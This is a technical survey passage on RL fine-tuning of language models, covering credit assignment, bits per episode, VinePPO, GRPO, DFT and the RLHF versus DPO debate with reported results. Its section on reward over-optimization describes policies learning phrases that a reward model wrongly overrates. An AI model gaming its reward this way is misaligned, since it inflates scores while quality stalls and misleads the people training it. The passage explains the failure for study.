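Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average gradient. The difference $R-b$, called the advantage, scales every token's gradient equally, even for tokens that didn't affect the result.

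A single sample can therefore credit the wrong token. In the example, the average reward is 0.6, so "That comes to 408" has an advantage of 0.4. With a learning rate of 1, the update raises the opening's logit by 0.36 and the logit of 408 by only 0.16. When the same opening precedes 398, the advantage is −0.6 and the opening's logit falls by 0.54. The opening's logit rises 60% of the time and falls 40% of the time, so the changes cancel on average.

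The changes to the number don't cancel. Sampling 408 raises 408's logit by 0.16, and sampling 398 also raises it, by 0.36, because the penalty on 398 moves probability to 408. The average rise is 0.24. By contrast, the average change to the opening's logit in a batch of 100 samples is zero, give or take about 0.015.

In general, the average weight on a token is the amount by which choosing it changes the expected reward:

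$$A_t=\mathbb{E}[R\mid x,y_{\le t}]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid x,y_{<t}].$$

The cancellation depends on sampling from the current policy, so that each wording appears with right and wrong answers in the proportions the model currently produces. Repeated SFT on one demonstration keeps raising the probability of "The product is" because nothing cancels the increase.

### How little information an episode supplies

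The disadvantage of a single score is that it takes many samples to find out which tokens mattered. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess without a coach, where you find out only whether you won.

*LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and Thinking Machines, 2025) estimates how much a model can learn from one episode, which consists of a sampled response and its reward. The gradient of the response's log-probability doesn't depend on the reward, so only the advantage adds information about what earns a reward. If the reward only marks the response as right or wrong, the advantage provides at most one bit per episode, however long the response is.

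A reward that records only success or failure often provides less than one bit of information per episode. A model that succeeds half the time gets a full bit from each episode, but one that succeeds 1% of the time gets about 0.08 bits on average, and one that never succeeds gets none.

In one experiment, a model trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 samples each. Each sample supplied at most one bit, for a total of at most 320,000 bits. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes, which supplied at most 5.3 million bits. SFT datasets typically contain about one bit per token of information that the model can't predict, so by this count 5,300 demonstrations of 1,000 tokens each would also contain about 5.3 million bits.

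Such small totals suggest that reinforcement learning needs to change a model very little. Thinking Machines found that, on mathematics problems, training 3 million parameters added to a Llama model worked as well as training all 8 billion of its own. This result fits the estimate but is a weak test of it, since 3 million parameters can store far more than 320,000 bits.

The limit applies to policy-gradient methods that use a single score, and other methods could learn more from each episode. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise attributes the limit to the single score rather than to reinforcement learning itself, and notes that many environments with verifiers also provide text feedback.

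*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, suggests that so few bits can improve a model so much because they concern success at the task, unlike most of the bits in a demonstration. The same explanation applies to comparisons. A few such bits would be enough when pretraining has already brought the model close to the desired behavior, but not for learning a language from scratch.

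The essay's supporting evidence is weaker. SFT on a model's own successful answers does worse than reinforcement learning, which the essay attributes to noise from predicting every token. But with rewards of 1 or 0 and no baseline, REINFORCE is the same as SFT on correct answers sampled from the current model, so any difference must come from something else, such as older samples or penalties for wrong answers.

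### Does finer credit help?

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, tested whether RLHF needs to treat tokens as separate actions at all. They trained Pythia and Llama models with about 7 billion parameters on Reddit summaries and dialogue. REINFORCE treated the whole response as one action and used the average past reward as its baseline. A "vanilla" policy gradient treated each token as an action and learned a separate baseline for each partial response. PPO relied more heavily on such learned predictions. GPT-4 compared the results with reference responses:

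| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

Treating tokens separately brought no benefit. PPO's low score with Llama may instead be due to its short dialogue responses, which averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE. In a separate test, PPO earned more reward the less it relied on predictions for partial responses.

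Ahmadian and colleagues got their best results from REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which samples several responses and uses the average reward of the others as each one's baseline. With four samples, it won 77.9% of the summary comparisons, against 73.2% for imitating the best of four. Both methods scored whole responses, so whole-response scoring can't explain that difference.

These experiments don't show that token-level credit is useless. The reward model scored only complete responses, so any credit for earlier tokens had to come from a learned prediction, which could be wrong.

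Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) replaced those predictions with direct measurements in *VinePPO*. They stopped a solution after each reasoning step, had the model finish it nine times, and counted how often the final answer was correct. Each step's credit was the change in that success rate. Suppose the rate is 40% at the start, 40% after the first step, 90% after the second and 100% after the last. The steps get credits of 0, 0.5 and 0.1, while REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.4 would give each of them 0.6.

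Most steps in a response turned out to have little or no effect on the chance of success. PPO's value network is supposed to detect the steps that matter, but for most of training it was barely better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. This may explain why methods such as GRPO can drop the network with little loss in performance.

Kazemnejad and colleagues changed only how PPO estimates credit, measuring it by sampling extra continuations of partial responses. The reward still depended only on the final answer. Models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters scored higher on two sets of mathematics problems with this method than with PPO, GRPO or RLOO. The smaller model matched PPO's best result in a ninth as many updates and a third of the time. However, each extra continuation also called the verifier again, so the method had more information about the reward as well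 as a better way of dividing it.

A process reward model also provides finer credit, by scoring each step directly. But a gain from using one could come from what the model learned in training about good reasoning, rather than from the finer credit. VinePPO avoids this ambiguity because it doesn't add such a model. Its results suggest that reinforcement learning succeeds despite having only one score per response, and that SFT is weak because its token-level loss measures similarity to a demonstration instead of each token's effect on quality.

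Assigning credit more finely within a response can also help when the training data is fixed. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that DPO weights every token equally, although most of the difference in quality between two responses emerges early. They cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one. This raised a Mistral model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 12.9% to 24.7%. With a stronger Llama model, the corrected rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the uncorrected rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2%. The cut also prevents DPO from learning to prefer longer responses, so better credit assignment may not explain the whole gain.

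### GRPO as filtered SFT

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that giving every token the same credit turns GRPO into a form of SFT. They drop the KL penalty and assume that updates are small enough to avoid clipping. With right-or-wrong rewards, this leaves SFT with a positive weight for correct responses and a negative one for incorrect responses, much like the shared gradient in *DeepSeekMath*.

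"Filtered iterative SFT" samples responses from the current model, checks the answers and gives correct and incorrect responses equal weight. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B reached 91.5% with this method and 92.1% with GRPO. On Countdown, where the model must combine numbers to reach a target, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 65.9% with filtered iterative SFT, 71.4% with GRPO and 53.6% when trained only on correct responses.

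The equivalence holds under these assumptions, and it shows that GRPO doesn't need a special token-level loss to work. But it doesn't make GRPO equivalent to SFT on demonstrations, because the filtered method still uses fresh samples, a verifier that scores whole responses, and penalties for bad answers.

Samineni and colleagues also attribute GRPO's long responses to uniform credit across tokens. GRPO divides a response's weight by its length, so each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token one. Wrong answers grew longer under GRPO and under the filtered method with penalties, but not when training used only correct answers. The argument depends on the division by length, because equal credit alone would not reduce the penalty per token in longer wrong answers.

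### Reweighting the tokens in SFT

If SFT's problem is that it treats all tokens as equally important, changing their weights might fix it without any reward. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, begin by rewriting the SFT gradient for a demonstration $y^*$ as a policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

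In this form, SFT rewards only an exact copy of the demonstration, and the reward is larger the less likely the copy was. They blame the factor $1/\pi_\theta$ for SFT's poor generalization. Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability $p$. The push on the target token's logit changes from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$:

| Probability of the target token | Push under SFT | Push under DFT |
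|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

DFT thus almost ignores tokens that the model finds very unlikely. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 worked solutions, or on its own answers to 100,000 questions, and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 15.9% |
| SFT on worked solutions | 18.0% |
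| DFT on worked solutions | 31.6% |
| SFT on its own correct answers | 24.0% |
| PPO | 28.7% |
| GRPO | 32.0% |
| DFT on its own correct answers | 35.4% |

Reweighted SFT closed the gap with GRPO in this experiment. After training with DFT, the tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly connecting words and punctuation, as we would expect if SFT wastes training on wording.

DFT probably doesn't close the gap in general. The comparison with reinforcement learning covered only one model, from a family that can improve greatly even with random rewards. DFT also makes already likely outputs more likely, so much of its gain may be sharpening. Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which favors models with more concentrated probabilities, and they reported no pass@$k$ curves. On Llama-3.1-8B, DFT raised accuracy from 1.0% to 11.0%, compared with 6.3% for SFT, but they ran no reinforcement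 learning on that model.

The theory behind DFT is also shaky. The factor $1/\pi_\theta$ is large only when the model rarely samples the demonstration, and that rarity cancels the large factor, so SFT doesn't give unlikely demonstrations extra weight. Weighting whole responses by their probability, as the derivation first suggests, left accuracy at 15.8%. The researchers attribute this to how small those probabilities are.

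DFT works badly when a model needs to learn something new. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Shen and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, giving easy tokens less weight so that rare, important ones have more influence. Either approach can fail, because a token with a probability of 1% may be an unusual synonym or the step that solves the problem. Its probability alone isn't enough to tell which, but we can find out by sampling the model's answers with and without the token and scoring them.

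## Reward models may generalize better than policies

RLHF fits a reward model to raters' comparisons before it trains the policy, whereas DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons. RLHF still tends to produce better policies, even though its reward model learns about raters' preferences only from comparisons that DPO also uses. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this is because a neural network needs fewer comparisons to learn how to score responses than to learn how to write good ones.

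### Why the reward model shouldn't help

The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, makes the puzzle precise. Write $W$ for what raters want, $D$ for their comparisons and $\hat r$ for a reward model trained on $D$. Then

$$I(W;\hat r)\le I(W;D),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Training can lose information about what raters want, but it can't create any. Sampling new responses doesn't create any either, since they come from the policy and no rater sees them. The pretrained network also contains information about what people like, but RLHF and DPO can start from the same network.

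Swamy and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, the two methods produce the same policy. A policy can serve as a reward model if its score for a response is the response's log-probability:

$$r_\pi(x,y)=\sum_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

This is a token-wise reward model, meaning that it adds up one number per token, whereas an ordinary reward model is global and scores the whole response at once. The theorem assumes that the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of scoring functions, and that every stage of training finds an exact optimum. It also uses an entropy bonus, $H(\pi)$, which encourages varied output, in place of RLHF's KL penalty because this simplifies the algebra.

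The proof has two steps. Fitting a reward model and fitting a policy directly both minimize the Bradley–Terry loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same one, and $\hat r(x,y)=\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)$. RLHF then looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)]+H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x)]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

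A KL divergence can't be negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore $\hat\pi$, which direct training already finds.

Suppose there are only two possible responses and raters choose the first one 75% of the time. Direct training gives the first response a probability of 75%. A reward model scores it 1.10 higher than the second. Since $e^{1.10}\approx3$, the best policy with the entropy bonus produces the first response three times as often as the second, which is again 75% of the time.

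A second version of the theorem covers DPO and the usual KL penalty. It also assumes that the network can represent the policies that would be optimal if it could represent any policy. Both versions hold for any number of comparisons, even if the comparisons cover few of the possible responses.

The equivalence theorem is compatible with the coverage theorem of Song and colleagues, who showed that DPO can move probability to a response C that nobody has judged. A reward model trained only on comparisons between A and B could also give C a score that is far too high, and RLHF would then produce C. The equivalence theorem describes the set of solutions that fit the data equally well, but it doesn't determine which of them training will find.

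Swamy and colleagues prove a related result for self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which treats demonstrations as preferred responses and the model's own samples as rejected ones. With a linear loss, SPIN's average update is the same as SFT's, because penalizing all of a model's samples equally has no effect on average.

### Simple rules with complicated solutions

The explanation Swamy and colleagues favor needs two assumptions. The first is that the task has a generation–verification gap, meaning the rule for scoring responses is simpler than the policy that scores best under it. The second is that neural networks can learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. If both are true, fitting a reward model first finds a fairly simple rule, and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for it. RLHF therefore effectively chooses only among policies that are best for some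 simple rule, while DPO has to choose among all policies.

Their example is a maze. To learn an accurate reward model, a network only has to see that paths to the exit that don't cross a wall are better than all other paths. To learn the policy directly, it has to see which direction is best in every cell. In a maze of 400 cells, that is up to 400 separate facts. Given the rule and a map, however, a program can work out every turn without any more feedback. (Swamy and colleagues use the maze to explain why a reward model might benefit from more varied data than a policy, but it illustrates their main hypothesis too.)

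Searching a smaller set takes less data. By the earlier bit count, picking out one of a million policies takes at least 20 error-free comparisons, but if only 1,000 of them are best for some simple rule, 10 could be enough to pick one of those. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the restriction is an assumption about the task, not information from raters. If no simple rule describes what raters want, the restriction may exclude the right policy.

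Under a further theorem, RLHF with any set of simple reward models gives the same result as direct training restricted to the best policies for those models, provided the network can represent them. DPO would therefore do just as well if it could search only those policies. But Swamy and colleagues know of no way to impose that restriction except by fitting a simple reward model and then optimizing it.

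Ng and Russell made a similar argument in 2000 for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations and then trains a policy on it. They implicitly assumed that there were far fewer possible reward functions than policies. That assumption doesn't fit RLHF, where the reward model is often as large as the policy and can represent equally complicated functions. The newer hypothesis therefore relies on the tendency of large networks to learn simple functions first. It doesn't depend on which of several theories correctly explains this tendency.

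DPO also fits a kind of reward model, so it isn't obvious why it shouldn't benefit from a simple rule. The reason is that DPO's model has to express the rule through next-token probabilities. For the best policy under a reward $r$, with the entropy bonus, the logit of token $a$ after prefix $s$ is

$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\text{ starting with }s,a}e^{r(x,y)},$$

up to a constant that is the same for every token. Each logit summarizes the rewards of all the responses that could follow. In the maze, this means knowing how good all the routes are after each turn, which amounts to having solved the maze. Converting these numbers into a policy is easy, but getting them from the rule requires reinforcement learning or a similar search.

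### Two different gaps

The generation–verification gap is between two functions that a network could learn from the same data. It is easy to confuse with the gap between raters' ability to judge and their ability to write.

Suppose a rater writes perfect summaries and always picks the better of two, so they judge no better than they write. A network trained on 1,000 of the rater's comparisons might still learn what makes a summary good long before it learned to write one, so RLHF could beat DPO, and also SFT on the rater's perfect summaries. Inverse reinforcement learning could fit a reward model to those summaries without any comparisons. Swamy and colleagues cite several studies in which methods of this kind beat SFT.

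The opposite case is also possible. A person may recognize a perfect two-word title they would never have thought of, even though a policy that writes two words may be no more complicated than a rule for scoring them. The person's comparisons would then contain information their demonstrations lacked, but fitting a reward model first would have little advantage over DPO.

Comparing RLHF with DPO on the same preference data can therefore reveal a generation–verification gap, but it can't measure the gap between judging and writing.

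### Online and offline DPO on the same comparisons

Swamy and colleagues tested their hypothesis on the Reddit summarization task using Pythia, a family of open language models. They fine-tuned each model on about 117,000 demonstrations, then trained both an offline DPO policy and a global reward model from that SFT model, using about 93,000 human comparisons.

For online DPO, the starting policy wrote 25 summaries of each post. The reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. The loss and the settings were the same as for offline DPO, so only the training pairs differed. GPT-4o then compared the policies' summaries of 600 posts with human-written references. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports these win rates, averaged over three runs:

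| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | Not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by about 6 points with the same number of updates. It also improved policies that had already trained on the same human comparisons. At 1.4 billion parameters, it added 9.6 points after offline DPO, while a second offline pass added only 2.5. But offline DPO achieved most of the improvement over SFT without a separate reward model or new samples. At that size, offline DPO gained 23.5 points over SFT, and online DPO from the same starting model gained 29.9.

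Because GPT-4o might favor some quirk of the online policies, Swamy and colleagues also measured how well the policies did on a version of the training objective, which combines fit to the human comparisons with distance from the reference policy. Online DPO improved this measure too, so offline DPO may not have found the best solution available to it, although the equivalence theorem assumes that it does. The gain from a second offline pass also suggests this.

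The researchers argue that optimization was equally imperfect for both methods, so it shouldn't explain the difference. But the two methods used different training pairs. The best and worst of 25 summaries may differ more clearly than the two summaries in a human comparison, and a reward model always ranks the same pair the same way, while human raters disagree. The policy trained on the reward model's rankings could therefore learn more from each update, even if the reward model hadn't found a simpler rule.

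The starting policy generated all the "online" samples before training began, as in the first DPO setting that Lanchantin and colleagues tested. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about continual sampling.

### The rival explanations

Tang and colleagues concluded that samples from the current policy are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object, citing the data-processing argument and adding that, given a reward model, one could in principle calculate the best policy without sampling. So fresh samples aren't strictly necessary, but a real training run might still learn better from them, as Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment suggests.

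Song and colleagues attribute the gap to fresh samples, which let RLHF control the policy's distance from the reference policy. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but doubt that it explains the whole gap. DPO still falls short of fully online methods when it is given a KL penalty estimated from fresh samples. SimPO, an offline method with no explicit penalty for moving away from the reference policy, does well on several benchmarks. In Swamy and colleagues' own experiments, online and offline DPO used the same form of regularization.

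Another possibility is that extra samples make the solution easier to find even if they contain no new information. Filling in more squares of a Sudoku makes it easier, even if the original squares already allowed only one solution. To test this, Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO, using more prompts from the same source. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one, but the original set may already have been large enough to provide most of the benefit.

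They also considered whether reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. The human comparisons covered summaries from many different models. The researchers replaced them with pairs written only by the SFT model, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. If varied data had caused the gap, it should have shrunk:

| Training, 1.4 billion parameters | Human comparisons, many models' summaries | GPT-4o comparisons, SFT model's summaries |
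|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 56.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 65.2% |

Swamy and colleagues emphasize the last row, where online DPO still improved on offline DPO by 8.4 points. But the gap between offline DPO and online DPO from the same starting model shrank from 6.4 points to 2. They find this unsurprising, because both methods now trained on summaries by the same model, and online DPO only replaced GPT-4o's labels with the reward model's.

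However, the hypothesis doesn't easily explain this result. Online DPO still used a separate reward model, so restricting the search to policies that are best for simple rules should have helped about as much as before. Much of the original 6.4-point gap may have come from training on the model's own summaries. That would also fit the 8.4-point gain, which involved a second round of training on new samples from an improved policy. The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it changed both the source of the summaries and the judge comparing them.

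### Which reward models rank best

If scoring is easier to learn than writing, a global reward model should beat a token-wise one trained on the same comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares three kinds of reward model on held-out human comparisons, using validation likelihood, roughly the probability that each model gave to the raters' actual choices:

| Reward model | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
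|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.593 | 0.610 |
| Token-wise, no reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| DPO (token-wise, with reference policy) | 0.526 | 0.545 |

Switching from global to token-wise scores lowered the likelihood even without a reference policy, and adding one lowered it further. The global models did better even on comparisons from the same source as their training data, so their advantage didn't depend on unfamiliar text.

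These likelihoods don't show how often each model ranked a pair correctly. A model that always gives the right response a probability of 0.55 ranks every pair correctly, but its likelihood is only 0.55. The global models also used a learning rate ten times as high as the others did.

Best-of-n sampling is a better test of ranking, because only the order of the scores matters. Each reward model picked the summary it scored highest from up to 25 written by an SFT or offline DPO policy. With enough summaries to choose from, the three kinds of reward model ranked in the same order as in the table, for both model sizes and both kinds of policy. The global models' advantage therefore extends to summaries from policies outside the comparison data.

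Swamy and colleagues also varied the size of the global reward model. For a policy with 6.9 billion parameters, a reward model with 1.4 billion chose summaries about as well as one with 6.9 billion. For a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, larger reward models brought no clear benefit. Larger policies did write better summaries, which they take as a sign that scoring summaries is simpler than writing them.

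Noise in the comparisons could also explain why reward model size made no difference. People often disagreed about which of these summaries was better, and no reward model can predict random disagreement. With 93,000 noisy comparisons, small and large reward models might reach the same limit on accuracy even if the underlying rule were complicated.

If RLHF's advantage comes from needing less data, it should disappear when there is enough data. Swamy and colleagues trained on different fractions of the comparisons, but online DPO from the SFT model stayed about 10 to 12 points ahead of offline DPO. They conclude that even the full dataset is much too small to determine the policy directly. They add that as the data grows, the reward model may learn a more complicated rule that is still simpler than the policy.

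This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a shrinking gap would support it but a constant gap wouldn't count against it. The size of the gap is also uncertain. The version submitted to ICLR 2026 leaves out this experiment, and the gap in its main comparison is only about 6 points.

### Two tasks where the advantage disappeared

If the hypothesis is right, online DPO should have no advantage on a task where writing is no more complicated than scoring. To test this, Swamy and colleagues tried two ways to create such a task.

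One experiment used two-word summaries. If a response were a single token, one could compute the best policy directly by exponentiating and rescaling the scores, without any search. Two-word responses are close to that case. GPT-4o wrote the pairs, chose the winners, wrote the reference summaries and judged the results, on 6,000 posts instead of 600. The SFT model won 6.3% of the time, offline DPO 21.9%, and online DPO starting from the offline policy 23.2%. Online DPO added 1.3 points over offline DPO, compared with 9.6 for ordinary summaries.

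Most of the other explanations for reinforcement learning's advantage predict the same thing. In a two-word summary, the policy has little chance to compound its mistakes, and credit is less likely to go to the wrong token. There are also fewer sensible responses, so a fixed dataset probably covers a larger share of them. The policy wrote its 25 samples at a low temperature, which makes output less varied, and many of the two-word summaries may have been identical. The result fits the generation–verification gap but doesn't favor it over these alternatives.

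The other test made scoring more complicated by using ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-L measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference, which neither the policy nor the reward model could see. To score summaries perfectly, a reward model would have to memorize the reference for every post, and a policy that had memorized the references could write them out. Offline DPO scored 0.354, online DPO on top of it scored 0.352, and a second offline pass scored 0.358.

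This result also has a simpler interpretation. A reward model can't learn to match a reference it has no way of predicting, so its scores for new posts will be inaccurate, and training on them shouldn't help, however hard it is to write a good summary. A stronger test would use a complicated rule that a reward model could still learn accurately from a reasonable amount of data.

All of these experiments used variations on one task, with models from one family and mostly GPT-4o as the judge. The hypothesis also predicts a larger advantage on tasks that need long-range planning, such as extended conversations or work by AI agents, but Swamy and colleagues leave this for others to test. Testing this would be more informative than finding another task where the advantage disappears, especially if the experiment kept the source and freshness of the samples the same.

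### Does scoring with a policy require learning to write?

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation for the weakness of DPO's reward model. The paper calls this model implicit because its score, $s_\theta$, is computed from the policy's own probabilities and the scaling factor $\beta$. An ordinary reward model is explicit. Both kinds can use the same network, data and loss.

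On tasks where writing is harder than checking, one might expect an implicit reward model to struggle, because raising a response's score also makes the policy more likely to write it. Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't have to learn to write. Suppose it scores every correct response higher than every incorrect one by a margin of $\delta$. This is possible even if the policy's total probability of writing a correct response satisfies

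$$\pi(\text{correct}\mid x)\le e^{\delta/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct}\mid x).$$

With $\delta/\beta=3$, the probability need not rise by more than a factor of about 20. If the reference policy is right once in a billion attempts, the new policy may be right only once in 50 million and still rank every pair correctly.

They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. A route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. After training on pairs of correct and incorrect routes, an implicit reward model based on Pythia-1B ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an explicit one. The implicit reward model is also a policy, but it never produced a correct route when asked to write one.

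This undermines Swamy and colleagues' claim that token-wise reward models rank worse because they must learn something as complicated as a policy, but it doesn't refute the rest of their argument. Razin and colleagues accept that generation–verification gaps may still explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO. The Hamiltonian experiment also shows that a policy can learn to rank responses without learning to write them, much as the offline policies did in Tang and colleagues' study.

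The theorem also does not show that RLHF would have found the routes, because with the same margin and $\beta$, the ideal RLHF policy has the same limit on its probability of writing a correct response. RLHF would need a larger margin or a smaller KL penalty to make correct routes common.

### Learning the words instead of the meaning

Razin and colleagues trace the weakness of implicit reward models to their reliance on particular words. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, written $h$. If training changes only the final layer, one update on a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ changes the score of a new response $y$ in proportion to

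$$\langle h_y,\;h_{y_w}-h_{y_l}\rangle.$$

The new response's score rises if its representation is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. Since these representations partly capture meaning, a paraphrase of the chosen response should also get a higher score, even if the two share no words.

An implicit reward model's score depends on the specific tokens in a response. When the model learns to prefer "Yes" to "No", the update raises the logit of "Yes" and lowers that of "No". If the internal representations stay fixed, the update doesn't change the logits of "Sure" and "Nope", so the model never learns which of those two is better. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses, the implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on responses that never appeared in training, while an explicit one can do much better if its representations are good. With longer responses, an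 update can lower the score of a paraphrase of the chosen response, because raising the probability of the chosen response's words leaves less probability for the paraphrase's words.

In an experiment, they wrote four responses expressing agreement and four expressing disagreement, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. This time, training could change every part of the network. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than chance.

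They then trained both kinds of reward model on public comparison datasets, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives their average accuracy:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
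| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did much better when the topic stayed the same but the wording changed. But when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code, the implicit ones were almost 10 points more accurate. Razin and colleagues do not explain this advantage. The claim that reward models generalize better than policies is therefore too broad, even if it is limited to ranking responses.

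Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had found a more uniform pattern. They trained Gemma and Mistral models with 2 or 7 billion parameters on three chat datasets. The explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit one in 52% of experiments on new comparisons from the same dataset, and in over 90% on comparisons from other datasets. The average difference across their five settings was 3% and the largest was 7%. The explicit models did better both when the prompts changed and when a different model wrote the responses.

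The two studies may agree about unfamiliar data, because Lin and colleagues didn't train or test on mathematics or code as a separate domain. They disagree about familiar data, where Razin and colleagues found a large gap on chat and Lin and colleagues found almost none. This disagreement matters for Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis, which predicts that explicit models do better on familiar data as well. Lin and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each kind of model, so differences in training may explain part of the disagreement.

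They also tested whether a better reward model leads to a better policy. They trained Gemma-2B with DPO, then continued for two rounds in which the policy generated new responses and a reward model labeled them. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 10.1% after the initial DPO. It rose to 13.9% with labels from an explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the DPO policy. Both runs used the same algorithm, so an explicit reward model can improve the final policy beyond what new samples alone achieve. The experiment can't show whether the reward model helped by learning a simpler rule or by depending less on particular words.

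### When the theory favors each method

The equivalence theorem assumes that the reward model and the policy can represent the same scoring functions. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when one or both can't represent the right function. Even with perfect optimization, RLHF, DPO or online DPO can then perform best, depending on which of the two is limited. If both are limited in the same way, online DPO can beat both of the other methods. Online training can therefore have an advantage even without a shortage of comparisons.

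Shi and colleagues also study finite datasets. They construct a task with a sparse reward, roughly one that depends on only a few features of a response, and prove that RLHF can learn an effective reward model from far fewer comparisons than DPO. This is a concrete case of what Swamy and colleagues propose. Razin and colleagues point out that the construction relies on unusual reward models and on an estimation method designed for that reward. The proof shows that such an advantage can exist, but not that ordinary RLHF has it.

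Explicit reward models may also help reinforcement learning by spreading out the scores of different responses. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, they separated the scores more than implicit ones did, even after adjusting for scale. Earlier work had shown that policy-gradient methods learn slowly when all responses score about the same. This can't explain Swamy and colleagues' results, which came from online DPO, because online DPO uses only the order of the scores.

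### Reward models fail too

A reward model can rank most new responses correctly and still overrate some. As training continues, the policy may learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates, so their scores keep rising while their quality stops improving or falls. Researchers call this over-optimization. Lin and colleagues attribute it to training reward models on a fixed set of comparisons and then using them to score text unlike anything in that set.

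Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the reward model wrongly give the response an enormous score. This error hardly affects the reward model's average accuracy. If the policy writes 25 responses and the highest-scoring one is kept, that response will contain the phrase about 2.5% of the time. With 1,000 responses, it will contain the phrase about 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make the phrase even more common, because each reward for the phrase makes the policy more likely to use it again.

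Swamy and colleagues cite over-optimization as a reason to doubt that reward models generalize well to unfamiliar responses in general. Razin and colleagues' results support that doubt. Their explicit reward models lost almost 9 points of accuracy on reworded responses, and those trained on mathematics did no better than chance on chat and code. Training also steers a policy toward the reward model errors that raise its score.

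The reward model therefore needs to generalize better than the policy only on responses fairly close to the comparison data, and RLHF can use this advantage only while the KL penalty keeps the policy near that data. Collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest responses can extend the range, but then the policy also benefits from new information about what raters want.

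## Training on the best of the model's own samples

A developer who has a reward model or a verifier can use it without reinforcement learning. The simplest way is to let the model write several responses to each prompt and fine-tune it on the best ones. One round works like this:

1. Sample four responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the current model.
2. Score all 4,000 responses.
3. Keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt or, with a verifier, every correct response.
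4. Train the model on the kept responses with the ordinary SFT loss, often for several passes.
5. Stop there, or sample from the newly trained model and start again.

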